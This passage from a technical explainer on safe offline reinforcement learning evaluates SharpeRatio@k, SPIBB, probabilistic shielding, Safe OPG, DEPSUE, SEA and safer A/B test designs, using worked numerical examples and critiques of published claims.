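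Kiyohara and colleagues recommend testing at least four policies (k ≥ 4). They found that scores for k ≤ 3 could differ drastically from scores for larger k, because std@k fluctuated a lot. From k = 4 upwards, the comparison between estimators was stable on every task except CartPole and MountainCar.

The same instability appears in the example with ten candidates. Computed from only the selected policies, SharpeRatio@k is 6.0 at k = 2, falls to 1.4 at k = 3 and stays between 1.3 and 2.0 after that. The score at k = 2 is high mainly because the two selected policies, B and C, have similar values.

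This is a good reason not to judge an estimator by its SharpeRatio@2, but a weaker reason to expose users to more policies. A standard deviation calculated from two or three numbers is unreliable, and part of the stability at larger k is automatic, because all estimators select nearly the same policies as k approaches the size of the pool and their scores converge. In the example, an operator who tested four policies instead of two would add G and E, both worse than the current policy, and gain nothing.

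### When the better set gets the lower score

SharpeRatio@k can rank a set with a violation above one that is better in every respect. Here the baseline and the threshold are both 10:

| True values in the top-4 set | best@4 | std@4 | Rate@4 | SharpeRatio@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 11.9, 11.9, 9.8 | 14 | 1.48 | 0.25 | 2.69 |
| 20, 20, 12, 12 | 20 | 4.00 | 0 | 2.50 |

When both sets are ranked from best to worst, each of the four policies in the bottom row's set is better than the policy at the same rank in the other set. The bottom row's set also contains no violation, and no operator would prefer the other one. Its score is lower because its two policies worth 20 are far above the average, and a policy 4 points above the average raises the standard deviation as much as one 4 points below it. Adding the behaviour policy to both sets doesn't fix this, as the scores become 2.61 and 2.32.

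A single very good policy can also lower the score. If the best policy in the top row were worth 30 instead of 14, with the other three unchanged, SharpeRatio@4 would fall from 2.69 to 2.44. As the best policy's value grows without limit, the score approaches 4/√3, or about 2.31. An operator who used the score to choose between estimators could therefore reject an estimator because it found an exceptionally good policy.

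The score also doesn't depend on the size of the gain. Dividing every difference from the baseline by ten turns the top row into 10.4, 10.19, 10.19 and 9.98, which still scores 2.69. But the gain falls from 4 points to 0.4, which may be too small to justify the test.

If the calculation leaves out the behaviour policy, four almost identical policies that are each slightly better than the baseline have a standard deviation close to zero and a very high score. The operator would learn little more from testing all four than from testing one.

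The Sortino ratio, used in finance, partly solves this problem by counting only shortfalls below a target. With a target of 10, the only shortfall in the table is 0.2 points, from the policy worth 9.8. The set without a violation has no measured risk, so it gets an infinite score. This ranks the two sets correctly, but the ratio can't distinguish between two violation-free sets with very different gains.

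### One score or two

The argument for a combined score is that return and risk are each misleading on their own. Regret doesn't account for bad policies in the test, and the Hopper results show that the spread can be low even when the selections are poor. A benchmark also has to rank estimators, and separate measures of return and risk often produce no clear winner. Kazuhide Nakata, who led the research team, said in Tokyo Tech News that measuring risk and return together is crucial for safety in settings such as finance.

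Kiyohara and colleagues advise prioritizing SharpeRatio@k over the accuracy measures in critical applications such as medicine. They argue that it is the only measure in their comparison that takes safety into account. They compare it with mean squared error, rank correlation and regret, but not with the violation rate, which they included in SCOPE-RL.

The counterexample is a serious problem for this advice, because a hospital that chose between the two sets by SharpeRatio@4 would pick the one that contains a treatment policy worse than its current one. SharpeRatio@k also cannot use a separate safety threshold. If a regulator requires a value of 12, the violation rate can use 12 as J̄, but SharpeRatio@k still measures gain relative to the behaviour policy and risk relative to the set's average.

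Reporting best@k and the violation rate separately avoids these problems. An operator can then set a limit on the violation rate and pick the selection method with the highest best@k among those that meet it. With a limit of zero, this gives the right answer in the counterexample. Operators with different limits can use the same published numbers, which a single ratio doesn't allow. Adding worst@k shows how bad the violations are.

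In the SCOPE-RL paper, Kiyohara and colleagues list best@k as a measure of return, the violation rate and std@k as measures of risk, and SharpeRatio@k as a measure of efficiency. SharpeRatio@k seems most useful as an extra column in a benchmark, where readers can look more closely at the policies behind a surprising score. For deployment, it is safer to use the separate measures of return and risk.

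### The cost of a bad trial

How many violations to accept, and how many policies to test, depends on what a bad trial costs compared with what a better policy would bring. Let n be the number of people who would get one extra policy during the test, and N the number who will get the winner afterwards. Testing the extra policy is worthwhile on average if

N × (expected increase in best@k) > n × (expected shortfall).

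The shortfall is how far the extra policy's value falls below the current policy's, or zero if it doesn't. An operator who considers harm worse than a missed benefit of the same size can multiply the right-hand side by a number greater than 1.

Suppose the extra policy has a 10% chance of beating all the others by 0.02 and a 50% chance of being 0.05 worse than the current policy. The expected increase in best@k is 0.002 and the expected shortfall is 0.025. The next table applies these numbers to a playlist test, where the outcome is a stream, and to a small medical trial, where it is a recovery.

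| | Playlist ranking | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed during the test (n) | 100,000 visits | 200 patients |
| Affected afterwards (N) | 10,000,000 visits | 2,000 patients |
| Expected benefit | 20,000 streams | 4 recoveries |
| Expected harm | 2,500 streams | 5 recoveries |

The playlist test is clearly worthwhile. The medical trial does more harm than good on average, even if losing a recovery counts no more than gaining one.

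The comparison still overstates the benefit of the medical trial, because best@k assumes that the live test finds the best policy. If about half of the patients recover, the difference between two groups of 200 has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the trial would often miss an improvement of 2 points. The corresponding standard error for the playlists is about 0.2 points. Splitting a fixed number of patients among more policies increases the trial's standard error.

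Mistakes also last longer in medicine. A music service can stop a bad playlist policy within a day, but a hospital may not learn for months that a treatment policy is worse.

A music service can therefore use a loose δ and keep testing more policies until the expected increase in best@k no longer justifies another test group. A hospital has good reason to require a strict δ and a high threshold, and to test only one or two of the policies that pass. If none passes, it keeps its current treatment policy and accepts that it may miss an improvement.

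## Can safer training or gradual deployment prevent violations?

The selection methods described so far try to reject bad policies from a given set of candidates. Safer learning algorithms can produce fewer bad candidates to begin with, and gradual deployment limits the damage if a bad one is still selected.

### Copying the behaviour policy where data are scarce

Many overestimates come from actions with few records. SPIBB, the method introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017), therefore lets the new policy differ from the behaviour policy only where the log contains enough data. It counts how often each action occurs in each situation. If the count is below a minimum N∧, the new policy copies the behaviour policy's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated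 value among those that meet the minimum.

Suppose the log has 100 visits to one square of a grid, and N∧ is 10:

| Action | Records | Estimated value | Behaviour policy | No restriction | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 60 | 10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 30 | 12 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Right | 6 | 20 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Down | 4 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

An unrestricted learner would always choose "right" because of six lucky records. SPIBB keeps the probability of "right" at 6% and transfers the probability of "up" to "left". It then re-estimates the values under the new policy and repeats the step for all squares until nothing changes.

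A variant lets the new policy lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. In this example, the policy would never choose "down" and would go left 94% of the time. The variant has no safety guarantee, but it was even safer than the original in the experiments by Laroche and colleagues.

SPIBB needs the behaviour policy's probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds when analysts have to estimate those probabilities from the log, provided the numbers of situations and actions are finite.

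### Why the guarantee needs so much data

With probability at least 1 − δ, the SPIBB policy is worse than the behaviour policy by at most

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) √( (2/N∧) ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − ( Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_b) ).

V_max is the largest possible return in absolute value, |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions, and the last bracket is the estimated gain in a model fitted to the log. The bound covers the model's errors for every well-recorded action at once, so it doesn't require a separate test set.

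In the earlier example with ten situations, a similar bound ruled out nothing when N∧ was 1,000, and a tight limit required millions of records for each action. If no action has at least N∧ records, SPIBB returns the behaviour policy, which is safe but no improvement.

The guarantee needs so much data mainly because small errors in the model can add up over many steps. The required N∧ grows with 1/(1 − γ)², and with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ) if the largest return also grows with the number of steps. Halving the allowed loss quadruples N∧. N∧ also grows with the number of situations, because the logarithm in the bound contains the factor 2^|S|. For a task with 118,000 situations and four actions, the logarithm is about 82,000. A later bound that Engelen and colleagues cite has |S|² instead, which reduces the logarithm to about 31.

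Researchers therefore usually choose a much smaller N∧ by trial and error. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses 10 because that seemed the best compromise. At such values the formula rules out nothing, so the evidence for safety comes from simulations. Laroche and colleagues repeated their experiments 100,000 times per setting. On randomly generated problems, SPIBB was safer than earlier methods and performed better on average.

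### Pooling records and blocking dangerous actions

Engelen and colleagues reduce the data requirement by pooling records. If a robot slips with the same probability on every icy square, a slip on one square is evidence about all of them. The analyst has to know which probabilities are equal but not their values. A second technique removes actions whose best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees, so the analyst needs no data about them.

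With N∧ = 200 and 1,024 runs per setting, pooling cut the data needed on two of five simulated tasks by a factor of more than 100. Removing hopeless actions had an effect on two tasks, and there it saved up to a factor of about 100. (A more exact version of this technique took six hours to check a single action.)

Pooling also made the worst runs worse on some tasks, because one wrong estimate affects many situations. On three tasks, some runs performed worse than the behaviour policy, and the drops were larger than with ordinary SPIBB. Raising N∧ to 1,000 reduced the problem on the task where the researchers tried it. Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses stayed within the allowed ζ, which was about 2,895 on a taxi task. This is weak reassurance, because with a discount factor of 0.9 or more, the ζ for these settings is larger than any possible loss.

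Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a different kind of protection. The user lists unsafe situations, such as a hole in the ice, and a "shield" blocks actions that are too likely to lead there. It works in three steps:

1. Use the log to compute an interval for the probability of each possible transition between situations.
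2. For each action, find the highest probability within those intervals of reaching an unsafe situation before the goal, assuming that the safest available actions follow.
3. Block the action if this probability exceeds a limit, which was 20% on three of the tasks and 1% on the fourth.

SPIBB then optimises over the remaining actions. The behaviour policy gets the same shield, so copying it no longer brings back blocked actions.

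The researchers compared SPIBB with and without the shield in 1,000 runs on each of four tasks, with N∧ between 3 and 7. The shield helped most when the log was small. On the largest task, a Pacman maze with 118,000 situations, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size.

The shield's formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. It gives 90% confidence that every permitted action is within the risk limit, but the limit applies to each action separately, so a policy that takes three actions in a row with a 20% risk each has a total risk of 49%. The confidence intervals are also wide. If a task has 500 possible transitions, an action with eight records has a margin of ±0.76 on each probability, and narrowing that to ±0.1 takes about 460 records. When no action meets the limit, the shield permits the ones that come closest, and the guarantee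 doesn't apply.

The analyst must also know which transitions are possible. SPIBB now improves on the shielded behaviour policy, which may earn less than the original, so the resulting policy can still have a lower expected return than the original, which counts as a violation.

### Safe OPG

SPIBB never takes an action that the behaviour policy never takes, which is a drawback for a service that adds new films or songs every week. Kiyohara and colleagues designed Safe OPG, in their 2025 paper on recommender systems, for one-step decisions with such new items. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated value that satisfies

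P( J(π) > J̄ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Split the log into two halves.
2. Adjust the policy slightly to raise Ĵ(π) + λR(π), computed on the first half. Here Ĵ comes from a reward model, and R(π) = mean[ r ln π(a|s) ] penalises the policy for giving a low probability to logged actions that earned a reward.
3. Compute the lower bound L on the policy's value from the second half, using the clipped empirical Bernstein bound.
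4. Update the strength of the penalty: λ ← max{ λ − 0.01 (L − J̄), 0 }.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 10,000 times in the experiments.

If L is 0.20 and the threshold is 0.25, λ rises by 0.0005 per step. The policy then moves closer to logged actions that worked, which usually raises L. Once L exceeds the threshold, λ falls again, and the policy can move further from those actions.

The repeated checks weaken the guarantee. Kiyohara and colleagues split the log to keep the policy independent of the test data. But every check changes λ, which changes the next policy, so from the second round on the policy depends on both halves. The test half affects training only through this one number, so with 250,000 records in that half the effect is probably small. But λ keeps falling until L is close to the threshold, where even a small overestimate can cause a violation. Dividing δ by 10,000 wouldn't strictly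 restore the guarantee, because the later policies aren't fixed in advance.

The paper's proof doesn't solve this problem. It shows that a solution satisfying the constraint exists, assuming that L on the second half always exceeds the threshold when R on the first half is high enough. The published algorithm also returns its final policy even if L is too low. An operator could solve both problems by reserving a third part of the log for a single final test, and using the behaviour policy if the new one fails.

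In the movie simulation described earlier, which used MovieLens ratings, Safe OPG met the 95% threshold in all 210 runs, and its lowest value was 97.4% of the behaviour policy's. But when the behaviour policy was bad, Safe OPG improved on it much less than the ordinary learning method did. With the worst of the seven, Safe OPG raised the value by 4% on average, while the ordinary method raised it by 42%, also without violations.

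Safe OPG's policies also rarely recommended new films. New films made up at least 10% of recommendations in only 30 of the 210 runs, and 28 of those 30 runs had the same behaviour policy.

This happens because importance weighting counts every recommendation of a new film as a reward of zero. A policy that is otherwise exactly as good as the behaviour policy can therefore give new films at most 5% of recommendations before the bound L falls below the 95% threshold, however large the log is. To give them 10%, it must do at least 5.6% better than the behaviour policy on the old films, which is hardly possible when the behaviour policy is already near-optimal.

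### DEPSUE and the safety margin

Kiyohara and colleagues' second method, DEPSUE, spreads the change over K deployments. The first policy comes from Safe OPG. Its deployment produces a new log, which includes some rewards for new films, so later bounds can give them credit. The operator also measures how far each deployed policy exceeded the threshold and carries the surplus forward as a safety margin. From the second deployment on, policy k must satisfy

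L(π_k) + r̄₁ + … + r̄ₖ₋₁ > k J̄,

where r̄ⱼ is the average reward measured during deployment j.

The constraint applies to the average over all deployments, so a single deployment may fall well below the threshold. Suppose the behaviour policy's value is 10 and the threshold is 9.5. If the first policy earns 10.5, the second needs a lower bound of only 8.5. If four policies in a row earn 10.5, the fifth needs a lower bound of only 5.5. The constraint would still hold if users in the fifth deployment got little more than half of what the behaviour policy would have given them.

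An average across deployments may be acceptable for a music service whose users stay through all five. It makes less sense in a hospital, where a good result for patients in January doesn't help those treated in May. Also requiring every policy to meet a fixed minimum would keep good results in one deployment from offsetting unacceptable results in another, but it would also reduce exploration. Each deployment involves a new test, so with δ = 5% and K = 5, the chance that at least one bound fails can be as high as 25%.

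In the MovieLens simulation, DEPSUE used the same total number of records as Safe OPG, split across deployments. The table shows average values relative to the behaviour policy. K = 1 is Safe OPG.

| Behaviour policy | Ordinary method | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 142% | 104% | 114% | 125% |
| Uniformly random | 102% | 101% | 101% | 102% |
| Best | 81% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

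More deployments recovered much of the lost improvement when the behaviour policy was bad. With K = 5, the policies gave new films at least 10% of recommendations in 103 of 210 runs. Both the average value and the share of new films rose over the five deployments, so the method generally didn't use its margin to deploy worse policies in this experiment. According to the main text, DEPSUE always satisfied the constraint, but the appendix lists five violations in 210 runs for K = 5.

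The label-matching experiment mentioned earlier used the Wiki10-31K dataset. The policy picks a label for each document from 10,000 options, 2,000 of which are new. A correct label earns a reward with probability 0.8 and an incorrect one with probability 0.2. The comparison included a simple method that follows the behaviour policy 95% of the time and otherwise picks a new label at random. Violations are out of 30 runs, and "new" is the share of choices that went to new labels.

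| Method | Poor behaviour policy: violations | Value | New | Near-optimal behaviour policy: violations | Value | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 84% | 17% | 30 | 56% | 13% |
| Cautious | 30 | 84% | 28% | 30 | 59% | 30% |
| 5% random new labels | 0 | 99% | 5% | 0 | 98% | 5% |
| DEPSUE, K = 1 | 0 | 109% | 9% | 0 | 104% | 1% |
| DEPSUE, K = 2 | 0 | 106% | 10% | 0 | 103% | 1% |
| DEPSUE, K = 5 | 0 | 103% | 11% | 2 | 97% | 2% |

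With a behaviour policy of medium quality, the ordinary and cautious methods again violated the threshold in all 30 runs, while DEPSUE never did. With K = 5 and the near-optimal behaviour policy, DEPSUE violated it in two of 30 runs, so the text's description of DEPSUE as satisfying the constraint "perfectly" is inaccurate. Those two violations are a rate of 6.7%, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a true rate of nearly 20%.

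In that setting, the simple method was better than DEPSUE with K = 5 on all three measures. It also always keeps at least 95% of the behaviour policy's value, because rewards are never negative and the behaviour policy still makes 95% of the choices. This guarantee requires no log, bound or δ. DEPSUE has an advantage when the behaviour policy is poor, because it can improve the return and try more new labels at the same time.

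### Limiting harm during a live test

Training can't rule out violations, so a live test remains the last check before full deployment. An operator can limit harm to users in the test by delaying the switch until the evidence is strong, restricting what the test may do, or shortening the test.

*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) presents the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA), which learns a new policy from the current policy's log while the current policy keeps running. SEA deploys the new policy only when the lower bound on the new policy's value reaches the upper bound on the current policy's value. The new policy then collects its own data, and the process continues.

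SEA guarantees that at any given time, the probability of deploying a worse policy is at most 2δ, or 10% with the paper's δ of 5%. The guarantee doesn't limit the risk over a whole run, which lasted up to a million rounds in the experiments. SEA also learns from the same records it uses for its bounds, so it has the same problem as Safe OPG.

In practice, SEA was very cautious. Jagerman and colleagues never saw it deploy a worse policy in their experiments. When they simulated a search engine with almost random clicks, SEA kept the current ranking on three datasets. A method that experiments freely performed worse than that ranking on one of them but found improvements on the other two.

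A version of SEA without the bounds, which just compared the two estimates, was also safe in every experiment and improved faster. On one text classification task, it earned 1,936 more rewards than the original policy after 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,083 for SEA. But the original policies were easy to beat because they were trained on at most 1% of the available data. The bounds would matter more if most new policies were slightly worse than the current one.

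*Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (SEPEC; Wan, Kveton and Song, 2022) presents a method for choosing a test policy that compares the current and new policies as precisely as possible while keeping at least a fraction 1 − ε of the current policy's value during the test. If nothing is known about the rewards, the test policy must take every action with at least 1 − ε times its probability under the current policy, since that action could be the only one that earns anything. An existing log relaxes this requirement, because the limit then only has to hold for rewards that are plausible given the log.

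Using the old log to plan the test can also make it more precise. Gupta and Maji fit a reward model to the log and then choose each action in proportion to

|π_new(a|s) − π_current(a|s)| × √u(s,a),

where u is the average squared error that remains after subtracting a predicted reward. The test therefore mostly leaves out actions that both policies take equally often. In simulations with 10,000 test interactions, the better of their two designs picked the worse policy 5% to 13% of the time, compared with 15% to 23% for a balanced A/B test.

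Getting this precision can make recommendations worse for users during the test. Suppose the current policy shows folk, jazz and pop playlists with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the new one with 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The next table assumes that all three are equally uncertain and that analysts use importance weighting. The last column is the largest share of the current policy's value that users could lose during the test.

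| Test | Folk | Jazz | Pop | Traffic for equal precision | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced A/B test | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 100 | 37.5% |
| 80% current, 20% new | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 115 | 15% |
| SEPEC with ε = 15% | 0.34 | 0.235 | 0.425 | 90 | 15% |
| Gupta and Maji's formula | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 51 | 97% |

SEPEC needs less traffic than the usual 80/20 split for the same limit on harm. Gupta and Maji's formula needs only about half the traffic of a balanced test, but it almost stops showing pop, even though users may like pop most. Their "safety backoff" picks an action at random 5% of the time. This keeps the importance weights from becoming extreme but doesn't protect users, so an operator worried about harm should add a limit like SEPEC's.

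Operators can also get more out of a test without changing what users see. Konishi and colleagues keep the ordinary A/B test but give each reward the weight

( π_A(a|s) − π_B(a|s) ) / ( π_A(a|s) + π_B(a|s) ),

and add the averages of the two groups. This estimates the difference between policies A and B, and the weights always lie between −1 and 1, so no single record can dominate. In a simulation with data from a video app, the usual comparison of averages needed 350 to 400 records to bring the rate of wrong choices down to 5%, and the weighted version needed 100 to 200. The method requires only that the operator records both policies' probabilities.
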